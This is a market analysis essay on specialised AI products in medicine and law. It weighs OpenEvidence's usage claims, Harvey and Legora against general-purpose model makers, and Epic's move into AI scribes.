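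The 950,000 people in the JAMA study are everyone who asked a question over two and a half years, including those who tried the app once. The 703,265 people used it in a single month. Both figures include physician assistants and nurse practitioners, so neither converts directly into a share of doctors.

The claim about monthly use is easy to believe. Shen counts 851,000 US physicians in direct patient care as of 2023, so a majority is about 426,000. If roughly 61% of the June users were physicians, most practising physicians used OpenEvidence that month.

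Daily use by a majority is much harder to accept. It would require the same 61% of June's users to be physicians who open the app on an average day, weekends included. The 30 million questions asked in May don't rule this out, since they average almost a million a day, or a little over two for each of those physicians. But that would leave almost no questions for nurse practitioners, physician assistants or doctors who ask ten in a shift.

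Outside evidence also points to a lower figure. In a November 2026 Doximity survey, more than half of physicians said they used AI of any kind daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). For the higher figure to be right, almost all of them would have to be using OpenEvidence, unless the true share is well above half. In a randomised study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), only 18 of the 101 participating physicians described themselves as daily AI users. That sample is small and came from social media and academic mailing lists, so the result isn't conclusive.

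OpenEvidence has not published a definition of daily use, according to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*. The most defensible reading is that more than half of US physicians use the product in a typical month and that hundreds of thousands of clinicians of all kinds use it each day.

Even on that reading, the product's reach is remarkable for something so new. It also leads other AI tools in surveys the company didn't run. At one large academic hospital in 2026, 66.7% of the hospitalists (doctors who treat inpatients) who answered a survey used AI in their practice, and 51.9% used OpenEvidence, according to datadrivenmed. That means nearly four in five of the AI users used OpenEvidence.

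Use also looks habitual. In the JAMA study, 90% of users came back from one month to the next. The share remaining after a year is surely higher than the 28% that would be left if a random tenth quit for good every month (0.9¹²), because occasional users are the most likely to drop out and some of them return later.

### Two other routes to doctors

Doximity already had a network of doctors when AI tools arrived, so it could offer an AI assistant to its existing users. It has since sought approval from hospitals too. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, counts more than 150 health systems that have reviewed and deployed its AI products, including eight of the top 20 US hospitals. Mullie is Doximity's head of medical AI, so this is a company figure, and it doesn't show how many doctors use the products.

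The two companies are now entering each other's markets. Doximity has an AI tool that answers clinical questions, and Asplund describes OpenEvidence's dialer as a direct attack on Doximity's core business.

UpToDate sells mainly to institutions. A hospital buys a licence that lets its clinicians read the articles without paying, though individuals can also subscribe. Shen puts UpToDate's reach at more than 3 million health professionals in over 190 countries as of September 2025. That number isn't comparable with OpenEvidence's figures, which measure active use by US clinicians.

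These routes probably fail at different speeds. If doctors lose interest in OpenEvidence, its traffic falls the same week. If they lose interest in UpToDate, the hospital keeps paying until the contract ends, so the owner, Wolters Kluwer, has time to respond. But the hospital can then remove thousands of users at once, including those who still like the product. A doctor who stops using Doximity's assistant may keep the account for the network or the phone calls, which gives the company a chance to win that doctor back.

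The examples of Doximity and UpToDate also weaken the claim that distribution comes first. Both reached doctors long before OpenEvidence existed, yet doctors liked OpenEvidence, and it became the leading AI tool among the surveyed hospitalists.

People who favour distribution can reply that the older companies moved late. Vera Health, a rival vendor, dates UpToDate's Expert AI to September 2025, by which time OpenEvidence claimed 40% of US physicians as users. On this view, the advantage goes to the company that first gets users into the new habit, and an audience for an older kind of product counts for less. That is reasonable, but it implies that a large audience is not enough if a competitor has the better product for a year or two.

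### What doctors chose when they could use anything

OpenEvidence (2026) announced in July that physicians in the NOHARM study had chosen its tool "over every other AI chatbot combined". The company called this a measure of "revealed preference", meaning what people do when they can choose for themselves.

The 101 physicians in the study each wrote management plans for six patients, based on real requests from generalists for a specialist's advice. For two patients, the physicians could use the internet and reference works without AI. For another two, Wu and colleagues gave them a chat window running GPT-5.4. For the last two, they could use any resource they liked, which produced 202 free-choice plans.

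OpenEvidence reported that physicians used its tool for 22.3% of those plans and used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other "external" AI for 19.8%, or about 45 plans against 40. If physicians had used external AI instead of OpenEvidence for three of the 45, the order would have reversed. The 2.5-point gap has a standard error of about 4.6 points, assuming nobody used both kinds of tool on the same plan. Physicians could name several resources for one plan, so some may have used both.

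The more important qualifier is "external", which excludes the study's own chat window. Physicians could apparently use that window for the free-choice cases too. Wu and colleagues counted 222 cases, handled by 72 physicians, in which the physician sent that assistant at least one message. Each physician had only two cases in the arm that supplied the assistant, so at most 144 of the 222 came from that arm. If nobody used the assistant in the arm that prohibited AI, at least 78 were free-choice cases. That is about 39% of the free-choice plans, well above OpenEvidence's 22.3%.

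OpenEvidence's announcement is therefore accurate about external tools but misleading about chatbots in general. The most-used AI in the free-choice arm was almost certainly a general-purpose model.

This doesn't show that physicians thought GPT-5.4 was better, because the chat window was already in front of them and some may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use it. OpenEvidence still seems to have been the AI product that physicians most often went out of their way to open, but convenience appears to have counted at least as much as loyalty. Prasad, in *Which AI will Medical Doctors Use?*, likewise expects that doctors who see suggestions while writing a note will be highly unlikely to look beyond them.

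In the same announcement, OpenEvidence wrote that daily use "cannot be bought, bundled, or engineered into a workflow". Less than five months later, it offered to build its product into every US hospital's EHR for free, which suggests that it also sees value in being on a screen physicians already use. Popularity is also an unreliable guide to quality, since only some of the tools that physicians picked were associated with better plans.

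### How easily the habit could break

OpenEvidence's history gives some support to Mandal and Sinha's view that distribution alone can't protect a company. The product spread quickly because doctors could start using it without paying, signing a contract or getting anyone's permission, and they can start using a rival on the same terms.

Doctors can adopt a new AI product without giving up the one they already use. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that clinicians regularly use both general-purpose and specialised models. A 2025 survey of more than 1,000 physicians, cited by datadrivenmed, found 71 AI applications in use. OpenEvidence accounted for 44.9% of the use they reported, so having many alternatives hasn't yet stopped one product from leading.

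Reaching users first might make a startup defensible if the alternatives give much the same answers. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) covers 1,315 comparisons from late 2025, in which physicians put their own questions to Doximity's assistant and to another tool, such as OpenEvidence, UpToDate or ChatGPT. In 67% of them, the physician rated the preferred answer "nearly the same" as the other or only a "bit better". Doximity ran the comparisons and its own product came out ahead, so the ranking deserves little weight. The finding that the answers were close is more credible because it is less favorable to Doximity.

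When answers are that close, a small difference in convenience can move a lot of questions without showing up in the usual figures. Suppose a doctor asks OpenEvidence ten clinical questions a week, then moves eight of them to a new rival inside the EHR. OpenEvidence has lost 80% of that doctor's use, but the doctor still counts as an active monthly user and as one of the 90% who return. OpenEvidence's share of each doctor's questions would show the loss, but the company can't measure that share from its own records because they don't include questions asked elsewhere.

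Some of OpenEvidence's newer features do make it harder for doctors to leave. A doctor who has uploaded patient documents, or who relies on the app for education credits, would lose something by switching. The app can also alert doctors to new evidence on a question they asked before, which a rival couldn't do without their question history. These protections depend on stored work and records, so they come from workflow as much as distribution, though having users first made them easier to build.

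The free hospital integration offers limited protection against competitors. It spares doctors from opening a separate app, and a hospital that has signed the privacy contract and connected its records has some reason to stay. But because the hospital pays no fee, it saves no money by dropping the first tool when it adds a second, and doctors could then find both in the same record.

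## The case that general-purpose models will replace specialised products

A company whose model runs an AI tool in a hospital's record system or on a lawyer's desktop could offer its own tool there too. Some people expect this to put most vertical AI companies out of business. They accept that the products are useful today, but think much of what these companies add makes up for weaknesses that later models won't have.

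Sceptics ask why anyone should pay for Harvey when the general model can already do the work, and each new model gives them more reason to ask. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins describe this view fairly in *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. They think better of Harvey than the sceptics do, but they call the argument serious and admit they don't know whether vertical legal AI can hold its position.

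The argument starts with the software that specialised products build around a model. A contract-review product might split a long agreement into pieces, prompt the model to review it clause by clause and then check for omissions. A model that can read the whole agreement and plan its own review makes most of that software unnecessary. OpenAI uses this argument to sell its model in *GPT‑6 Astra*, writing that most AI systems require businesses to prepare data, redesign workflows and build integrations first, and that "Astra changes that".

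Connectors are also supposed to make data less of an obstacle. A connector is a standard link that lets a model search and use another company's software. If AI can write most of the code, a rival or a customer can rebuild whatever is left of the specialised product.

Specialised products improve when the models they run on improve, but they can still lose their market if general-purpose chatbots improve faster. Suppose a legal product handles 70 of a firm's 100 routine tasks well enough, and a plain chatbot handles 40. Two model generations later, the product handles 95 and the chatbot handles 90. By paying for the specialised product, the firm now gets only five more tasks done than it would with the chatbot, down from 30.

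The change could also come suddenly. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) suggests that legal AI is of limited use on its own until it passes a hard-to-define threshold of dependability, after which it becomes immensely powerful. If so, the technology could improve slowly for years without changing customers' habits, then change them within a few months.

### What Harvey and Legora built

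Law is the best field in which to examine the argument because the model makers have entered it openly. Winston Weinberg, a litigation associate, and Gabe Pereyra, who had worked on language models at Google and Meta, launched Harvey in 2022 with early access to GPT-4. They offered lawyers a broad assistant because they thought "the models are the product", although the standard advice was to pick one narrow task.

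Allen & Overy, a large London law firm, let Harvey experiment inside the firm, then rolled the product out to 3,500 lawyers. Harvey learned from this what was stopping firms from using AI and invested in isolated computing environments, administrator controls and barriers between different clients' files. That work let it sell to other firms. The theory Harvey was founded on is less secure now, because the company that makes the model can also sell it to lawyers.

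Harvey's main features are an assistant that reviews and drafts documents, storage for each matter's files, saved workflows and a Microsoft Word add-in. It also offers tabular review, which answers the same questions about each contract in a large batch and puts the answers in a table. Legora, a Stockholm company, sells much the same product. Either can cost hundreds of pounds per lawyer per month, according to Legal Futures' *Meet Mike, the open-source AI challenger built by a City solicitor*.

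Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue by September 2026 and had more than 3,000 customers, up from 1,300 in March (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*). Stanciuc put its valuation at $15.6 billion, while the company itself put it at $15.5 billion (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*).

### The model makers enter law

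In February 2026 Anthropic released legal plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including a tool that marks up contracts. Shares in Thomson Reuters and in RELX, which owns LexisNexis, slumped, according to The Global Legal Post's *Anthropic extends legal reach with launch of 12 Claude practice area plugins*. The fall shows that investors feared these companies would lose customers to Anthropic, but it came too early to reflect actual losses.

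The larger release came in May, with 12 more plug-ins alongside the connectors. Each plug-in bundles tasks for one kind of legal work, such as employment law or mergers. According to Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), each one starts with a short interview about the firm's negotiating rules, risk tolerance, house style and who must approve what. The interview does a small part of the work that Gatto and Sheff want startups to do by sending engineers to sit with customers.

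Suppose a lawyer asks Claude to review a supplier's contract. A connector finds the firm's earlier deals in iManage, a document system, and gives Claude only the files the lawyer is allowed to open. Claude compares the draft with the firm's rules and marks up the changes in Word. A year or two ago, a firm would probably have needed a specialised vendor for this.

OpenAI hired Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract-software company Ironclad, in June to lead its legal products, according to Above the Law's *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI*. On 17 September, OpenAI launched Astra for Law. The product is GPT-6 Astra with added instructions for legal analysis and a search index of US cases, statutes, regulations and court rules that covers more than 230 million web addresses (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). The case law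 comes from CourtListener, a database run by a nonprofit.

OpenAI tested the additions on 200 legal research questions from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Astra for Law passed the overall correctness check on 54% of them, compared with 38.7% for the same model with ordinary web search. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, so the specialised layer was still improving answers in September 2026. This supports the case for specialised products, but OpenAI built the layer itself, largely from public material, so the result offers specialised companies little reassurance.

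At first, OpenAI let only selected firms use Astra for Law. On 17 November it released an updated version and let every customer of ChatGPT's business edition request access. The new version ranked first on the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, according to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). Claude had already scored 90.9% in May on BigLaw Bench, another of Harvey's benchmarks (Lichtenberg, *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings*, 2026). So Harvey's suppliers now use its own benchmarks to advertise to its customers.

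Google expanded its Gemini products for lawyers in August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026). Microsoft, whose in-house lawyers use Harvey, launched Copilot for Legal on 15 October with more than 20 legal skills, including contract review and obligation tracking. In *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant*, Ambrogi (2026) counted Microsoft as the fourth AI giant to enter the legal market in five months.

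As Mandal and Sinha would have predicted, OpenAI avoided much of the tedious work of integration because its partners built the 26 plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to legal software at launch. *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI didn't answer a request for the full list, the vendors emailed their own announcements, which suggests they were keen. They included Everlaw and Relativity, which hold evidence for litigation, and the document system NetDocuments. Each vendor had a good reason to join, since lawyers who work in ChatGPT might otherwise neglect its product. Together they gave OpenAI in one season much of the access that a startup negotiates one system at a time.

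### Software that lawyers build themselves

Will Chen, a former associate at the law firm Latham & Watkins, released Mike, a free alternative to Harvey and Legora, in spring 2026. Chen said that building the equivalent of their whole web application had taken two weeks. Mike has an assistant, a file store, tabular review and workflows, and it runs on Claude or Gemini. Firms can host it themselves and pay only for the model and their own computers.

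In Artificial Lawyer's *Mike, the Open Source Legal AI Platform* (2026), Chen said that a small or medium-sized firm could get Mike working, but that large firms would need more development. This limits the damage to Harvey, because large firms would save the most by switching. At an assumed £300 per lawyer per month, a firm with 1,000 lawyers pays £3.6 million a year, enough to pay for a good engineering team. A firm with ten lawyers pays £36,000, which wouldn't cover one engineer to maintain the free software.

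A substitute can affect prices even with few users. "Mike doesn't kill Harvey or Legora, but it absolutely changes the negotiation," James Harrison, a former IT director at the law firm Leigh Day, said in Legal IT Insider's *Mike OSS*. Harrison expected customers to ask at renewal what they were paying for. Alberta's home-made scribe gives a health system the same kind of leverage.

Some of the largest firms are building their own systems, at very different costs:

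- Kirkland & Ellis is spending $500 million of its own money on a platform that is meant to capture the firm's collective experience, according to LawFuel's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Bet Isn’t About Speed* (2026). The firm's annual revenue exceeds $10 billion.
- Morgan & Morgan, the largest US firm that represents plaintiffs, unveiled its own platform, MX2, in September, with a commitment of at least $1 billion to technology. This comes from LawFuel's *Morgan & Morgan Bets $1 Billion On Its Own AI* (2026).
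- At Quinn Emanuel, a partner named Christopher Kercher built the firm's litigation platform on Claude for a real trial, "with virtually no coding background".
- OpenAI's engineers helped Sullivan & Cromwell build a tool that checks a new deal against the firm's own negotiating rules and past agreements.

Kirkland's $500 million budget doesn't fully support either side of the debate. The firm would have little reason to spend that much on top of a general-purpose model if the model were enough. Kirkland evidently expects specialised software to be valuable, but it wants to own the software and keep its accumulated judgement away from vendors that also serve its competitors. Few firms could afford to do this, but those that can are also the customers a legal AI company would most like to have.

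Latham is developing its own AI while also working with OpenAI and Harvey. *Därför väljer advokatjätten att satsa miljoner på egen AI* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the firm bought servers with Nvidia chips and is adapting open models, which anyone can download and modify, to keep client data inside the firm and control costs. Latham also advises OpenAI on how Astra for Law should handle permissions and client instructions. In October it began developing tools with Harvey for setting up investment funds, according to *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* (Lewallen, 2026). A rich customer can evidently use all the alternatives at once, in which case Harvey keeps the account but has to keep competing for its share of the work.

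### The falling cost of rebuilding software

Chen told Artificial Lawyer that AI had fundamentally changed the speed of software development, and Mike is good evidence that the visible features of a young product have become easy to copy. It is weaker evidence that the rest of a product is easy to copy, because a company copying Harvey or Abridge sees only the screens and has to guess at the rules the original team learned from customer complaints.

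Customers know better than outsiders what their software needs to do. Kercher, for example, was preparing for a real trial and already knew what the software had to do. Shawn Curran, founder of the legal software company Jylo, told Legal IT Insider that software written by practising lawyers would almost certainly be more targeted than what the industry had built in the last 20 years. Curran sells a platform for building such tools, but his reasoning is sound. Lower coding costs probably help a large law firm replace its vendor more than they help an outsider copy the vendor's product.

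Writing code faster also does not speed up a hospital's security review. Even if an agent can write Abridge's order-matching software in a week, a rival still needs Epic's cooperation, the hospital's order lists and a clinical team willing to test the result. Those steps become a larger share of the total delay, and a startup protected mainly by the time it takes to build its software loses most of that protection.

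When models get cheaper to run, a specialised company benefits at first. Say it charges $300 per lawyer per month and spends $60 of that on models. If model prices fall by 90%, it spends only $6, and its monthly margin rises from $240 to $294 if it keeps its price the same. But a rival gets the same saving and can now charge $150 and keep $144. A firm that runs Mike also gets the saving. The company keeps its gain only if something other than cost stops customers from leaving, and whether anything does is disputed.

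Bills would probably fall by less than prices, because companies can spend part of the saving on stronger models and longer tasks. Harvey tries to keep some of the saving by sending each task to the cheapest model that can handle it well.

Harvey has also released its own model, Tenet, adapted from Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This makes Harvey less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't distinguish Harvey much from other startups, since they can adapt Kimi K3 too. The contract-review company Ivo has gone further and given away its own adapted model, according to LawFuel's *Ivo Becomes The First Legal AI Company to Publish a Free Open-Source* (2026).

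### What the model makers sell to hospitals and doctors

In January 2026 OpenAI announced OpenAI for Healthcare. It includes a version of ChatGPT for hospitals that answers clinical questions with citations, drafts discharge summaries and helps with prior authorisation requests. OpenAI also offers the privacy contract that US hospitals need. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare the same month, with connectors to PubMed, the standard diagnosis codes and Medicare's coverage rules.

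These products overlap with OpenEvidence's answers and with Abridge's work on codes and insurance approvals, but much less with the scribes. Neither company announced a scribe of its own, and OpenAI named Abridge and Ambience among the businesses building on its models. Other large technology companies are closer to that market. Microsoft sells the scribe it acquired with Nuance, and in 2023 Amazon announced HealthScribe, a service that lets software companies add note-drafting to their own products.

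It is harder to argue that general-purpose models will replace specialised products in medicine than in law. Vendors of law firms' document systems quickly offered connectors, but hospitals' patient records are held in systems whose vendors may sell a competing scribe. Some medical literature also requires a licence, though that doesn't establish how much the literature improves the answers. In law, a general-purpose model can undercut Harvey because Harvey is expensive. In medicine, OpenEvidence is already free to doctors, so a model maker would have to compete on quality or convenience.

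Convenience may be enough for general-purpose models to replace specialised products. When physicians in the NOHARM study could use any tool they liked, they apparently used the GPT-5.4 window in front of them more often than OpenEvidence. A hospital that buys ChatGPT for its administrators could give its doctors equally convenient access at little extra cost.

### How specialised companies reply

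Harvey's sales are the most direct evidence against replacement. Since Anthropic's first legal release in February, Harvey has more than doubled its customers and roughly doubled its revenue. If general-purpose models were already good substitutes, some of those customers would probably not have bought Harvey.

The figures are less reassuring on price. If revenue was about $200 million in March, Harvey's revenue per customer fell from around $154,000 that month to around $133,000 in September. Either smaller customers joining or discounts could explain the whole drop. Most of this growth also came before lawyers had much chance to buy from OpenAI or Microsoft, so the 2027 renewals will be a harder test.

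Specialised companies also point out that they can switch models. Harvey and Legora both run on Claude, and Harvey also drafts documents with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Being able to switch protects them if one supplier raises prices or falls behind. It helps less when all the main suppliers sell to lawyers, because Harvey then pays a competitor whichever model it picks. The headline of LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) makes the same point, describing the AI labs as collecting the rent. Open models would let specialised companies avoid paying a competitor, provided they stay close enough in quality to the best models.

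Model makers may still prefer to work with partners. They earn money whenever Harvey's customers use Harvey, and they don't have to support thousands of law firms themselves. Mark Pike, a lawyer at Anthropic, called the May release "a better together story" in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026). OpenAI named Harvey and Legora as customers for Astra for Law.

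Rudy DeFelice, a consultant to corporate legal teams, was less convinced in the same article. He called the overlap between Claude's plug-ins and the legal products built on Claude "obvious" and probably only a first step. The partnership also changes where lawyers work, because Harvey's connector lets them consult Harvey from inside Claude. This brings Harvey users, but those users form their daily habit around Claude. Harvey could become one of several sources that Claude draws on, and Anthropic would then have considerable influence over which one lawyers see first.

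Another reply is that general-purpose products don't fully meet professionals' needs. Zach Posner of The LegalTech Fund, which invests in legal technology companies, told Bloomberg that Anthropic might get 80% of the way there. He doubted that any company serving many professions would take the time to get the last 20% right.

OpenAI's own test suggests that the gap was still wide in September. Astra for Law failed 46% of the research questions even with its legal index. Good firms also miss AI errors. Lichtenberg reported that a few weeks before Anthropic's May release, rival lawyers found an AI hallucination in a bankruptcy filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, and the firm apologised to the judge.

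Specialised companies can sell protection against such errors. Few law firms have time to test every new model on real legal tasks, so a vendor that does it for them offers something worth paying for. Eve, a legal startup, says it scores each model on more than 24 measures, including citation accuracy.

A startup that builds on another company's model inherits that model's weaknesses. The startup's own software can check citations or force a second draft, but it's less clear that it can supply judgement the model lacks. As long as lawyers still have to review the work, a law firm can have them review drafts from Claude as easily as drafts from a specialised legal product like Harvey.

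Posner's reply weakens most as models improve, because better models cover more of the last 20%. The partnership reply also weakens, because a model maker needs a partner less once its own product satisfies the partner's customers. Switching models probably gets technically easier, since better models need less tailored prompting, but that also makes it easier for customers to switch.

Better models do least to weaken the arguments for specialised products that rest on trust and private information. A more capable model still needs Kirkland's permission to access the firm's past deals, and it still needs approval for use on a client's files. Chen, who set out to challenge Harvey and Legora, expects products with a distinctive use and heavy adoption across a firm to survive. But model makers can gain approval too. OpenAI already offers eligible firms a service that retains none of their data,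 and its work with Latham covers ethical walls, the barriers that keep one client's information from lawyers acting for another.

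## The case that health-record vendors will absorb clinical documentation

Epic already holds patients' charts, while a model maker needs a hospital's permission, and usually some help from the record vendor, before its model can read them. People who expect record vendors to win think this advantage outweighs anything a scribe company can build, because a clinical note draws on the record and has to be stored in it.

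An AI scribe writes a more useful note if it knows which drugs the patient takes and what happened at the last visit. Epic's scribe can draw on the whole record. Pennic (2026), in *The “Platform” Squeeze*, described outside scribes as guests in Epic's house, and a startup's scribe gets only the data that Epic's interfaces and the hospital allow.

Epic can also learn from the scribe startups it partners with. In Fierce Healthcare's *How Epic's AI moves could shake up the healthcare AI market* (2025), Adam Farren, chief executive of Canvas Medical, said these partnerships had let Epic see which uses worked and how clinicians used the software.

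A hospital that uses Epic has already signed a contract with the company, vetted its security and trained staff to use its software, so it can add Epic's scribe without vetting and taking on another vendor. Pennic adds that with a built-in scribe, the hospital doesn't have to send patient audio to a third party's cloud. That seems overstated, because Epic runs the scribe's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live*.

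Epic can also afford to charge little for a scribe because it earns most of its money elsewhere. Before the launch, rumours put the price at about $80 per clinician per month, well below most rivals' prices. Suppose a hospital values a startup's scribe at $220 a month per doctor and Epic's at $200. If the startup charges $150 and Epic charges $80, the hospital gains $70 per doctor from the startup's scribe and $120 from Epic's. It would therefore choose Epic's, despite valuing the startup's more, unless the startup cut its price below $100.

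Epic had 43.7% of US acute care hospitals in 2025, compared with 21.9% for Oracle Health and 14.7% for MEDITECH. The figures come from KLAS Research, which surveys buyers of health-care software, as reported in TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* (2026). Epic gained a net 77 hospitals that year, while Oracle Health lost a net 56.

Epic's share of hospitals understates its reach because its customers tend to be large. In 2024 it had 42.3% of hospitals but 54.9% of beds, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth*. Neither measure covers outpatient clinics, where scribes do much of their work.

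### How Epic went from partner to competitor

Epic began working with Microsoft on generative AI in 2023. A year later the two companies announced a project with several hospital groups to draft nurses' documentation from speech.

Abridge also had a close arrangement with Epic, called Abridge Inside, which let clinicians use its scribe without leaving Epic's software. The arrangement covered outpatient and emergency care at first. Abridge announced an extension to inpatient care shortly before Epic revealed its own scribe, according to *Healthtech AI Scribes*, Walker's October 2025 note for the research firm PitchBook.

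Epic announced its own AI charting tool at its annual customer meeting on 19 August 2025 and expected it to be ready for limited use by early 2026 (Digital Health News, *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool*, 2025). Some customers felt misled. One hospital executive complained to KLAS that Epic had told customers to choose a partner and then built the partner's product itself (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s ambient speech push could reshape market*, 2025).

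Epic released the tool, AI Charting, on 4 February 2026 as part of Art, its set of AI features for clinicians. The first version drafted the note, queued orders and let clinicians change the note's layout by voice. Abridge had needed Epic's cooperation to add orders to its own scribe.

Microsoft helps Epic build its scribe, AI Charting, and also sells a competing one. Farren suspected that Epic worried more about Microsoft than about Abridge, because Microsoft could use a scribe to get between Epic and its doctors. Unlike Abridge, Microsoft still earns something from Epic's scribe if its own loses customers.

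### Uptake since the release

At least seven organisations were using AI Charting when Epic released it, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). The first was Group Health Cooperative of South Central Wisconsin, a nonprofit health plan in Epic's home state with a little over 70,000 members. Epic, which sells the product, reported that early users spent about 26% less time on after-hours documentation, and the cooperative cited Epic data suggesting savings of up to 60 minutes a day.

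Epic quickly expanded the product, adding a version for nurses in March, when it was already piloting AI charting in other specialties (Southwick, 2026, *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback*). Houston Methodist was using the nursing version that month (Pennic, 2026, *HIMSS26*). Epic reports that paediatricians at OLVG, a teaching hospital in Amsterdam, cut their note-writing time per appointment by 31%.

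In August 2026 Epic introduced Ergo Visit, which finds patterns across a patient's record and guides the clinician through an outpatient appointment. According to *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026), Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with it, and only five physicians elsewhere were piloting it.

Epic's most impressive adoption figures cover products other than its scribe. It says 85% of its customers use some of its generative AI, but that includes tools for billing and patients. It also says clinicians use Art's Insights feature more than 16 million times a month, but Insights summarises the chart before a visit and doesn't write the note. Neither figure measures how many clinicians have switched from another scribe to Epic's.

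*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study in the American Journal of Managed Care, found that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals on Epic had adopted an ambient AI tool. Adoption was higher among larger and financially stronger hospitals. The hospitals without a scribe are therefore likely to be smaller and poorer, which makes them natural customers for a cheap one from a vendor they already use.

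Epic may also have many clinicians left to sell to in hospitals that already use a startup's scribe. Walker cites industry sources who put overall penetration at only about 10% in 2025. If a hospital has bought Abridge for 300 of its 2,000 clinicians, Epic can try to sell its own scribe for the other 1,700 without the hospital having to cancel its Abridge contract.

Bundling puts a tool in the hospital's software, but the hospital still has to decide how to use it. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, held back 50 of Epic's AI features in September 2026 and planned to introduce them gradually with clinical oversight, according to *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026).

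KLAS Research's *Epic AI* (2026), based on interviews with leaders at 30 Epic customers, found that most of the tools needed testing, tuning and some explaining to staff. Most of these customers found Epic's prices acceptable, but one director said that "the first year is much cheaper than year two", so a comparison based on introductory prices would make Epic look cheaper than it is.

### The startups' replies

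Walker doubted that Epic's first release would be a serious competitor. The launch was limited, and Walker thought Epic had long overstated how smoothly even its older components worked together. On this view, Epic announced the scribe early so that hospitals would delay signing long contracts with anyone else. Most hospital systems had yet to choose a long-term scribe vendor, so a delay would have helped Epic.

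The small number of hospitals at launch supports Walker's first point. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the product, which Walker judged four months before the release. Walker also expected well-funded startups to out-innovate the record vendors, but thought the startups' longer-term prospects depended on proper antitrust enforcement, which no startup can count on.

DeepScribe, another scribe company, emphasises difficult specialties. Its chief executive, Matthew Ko, told MedCity News that oncology, cardiology and surgical subspecialties vary too much for a general product to serve them well. KLAS's 2026 interviews offer some support for this, as specialists sometimes found Epic's chart summaries too generic. But those complaints concern a different Epic tool, and Epic is trying to close the gap with specialty pilots. An advantage in oncology also protects only the part of a hospital's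 contract that covers oncologists.

Customers' ratings are evidence of Abridge's quality. KLAS ranked it first among ambient scribes in its 2026 awards. The awards came out in the same week as Epic's AI Charting, so the ranking reflects how Abridge compared with Microsoft and other startups before customers had any real experience of Epic's product.

Oracle's built-in scribe has also had good early reviews, so a record vendor can evidently make one that its customers like. KLAS interviewed people at 17 organisations that used Oracle's scribe, and most said it was reducing documentation time and easing burnout, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health's Clinical AI Agent excels in EHR integration*.

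Startups also say they do much more than write notes. Abridge has moved into coding, insurance approvals and clinical questions, and Tom Kelly of Heidi told MedCity News that notes were only part of the support Heidi offers. Epic is working on many of the same tasks. More than 200 organisations were using its billing tool, Penny, in February 2026. Corey Miller, who helps run Epic's research and development, described a future version of Art that would check during the visit whether a patient's insurance covers a change of drug.

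The startups may still be better at these steps, but Epic's own software holds the patient's chart, orders and bill. Clinicians can use Abridge's decision-support assistant without its scribe, so if a hospital moves its notes to Epic, Abridge can try to keep doctors using the assistant to ask questions. It would then compete with OpenEvidence as well as Epic.

Supporting several record systems protects a startup more than it helps the startup keep any one customer. Punit Soni, the founder of Suki, told Fierce Healthcare that Suki works with Epic, Oracle Health, athenahealth and MEDITECH, and that no single record vendor's customers bring in much of its revenue. Suki can therefore survive losing its Epic business, but a hospital that uses only Epic gains nothing from Suki's connection to Oracle.

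Support for several record systems is more useful to Oracle's customers. In the KLAS market report, nearly a third of the Oracle Health customers sampled said Oracle's main record system was not in their long-term plans. If one of these hospitals expects to move to Epic in three years, it would be odd to train its doctors on a scribe that works only in Oracle's system. With Suki or Abridge, the doctors could keep the same scribe through the change.

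Some other record vendors don't want to absorb the scribe. Walker reports that athenahealth lets customers choose among approved outside scribes, including Abridge and Suki, and that NextGen Healthcare uses Nabla's technology for its own scribe. The argument about record vendors therefore applies mostly to Epic, and to a lesser extent Oracle.

### Which hospitals moved, stayed or used both

The first evidence came from a KLAS survey of 35 Epic customers in September 2025. Of these, 54% said they were likely or very likely to adopt Epic's scribe within two years. Most expected Epic to become their only scribe vendor eventually, just as it had replaced other outside tools. All five organisations without a scribe expected to adopt Epic's quickly.

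Among customers who already had a scribe, Microsoft's were the most confident about moving to Epic, partly because they disliked Microsoft's price and partly because Microsoft was helping to build the new product. Customers of Abridge, Ambience and other startups wanted to see a mature product first. KLAS interviewed people who had attended Epic's conference, so the sample was probably biased towards Epic. The interviewees were also describing plans for a product that nobody could yet buy.

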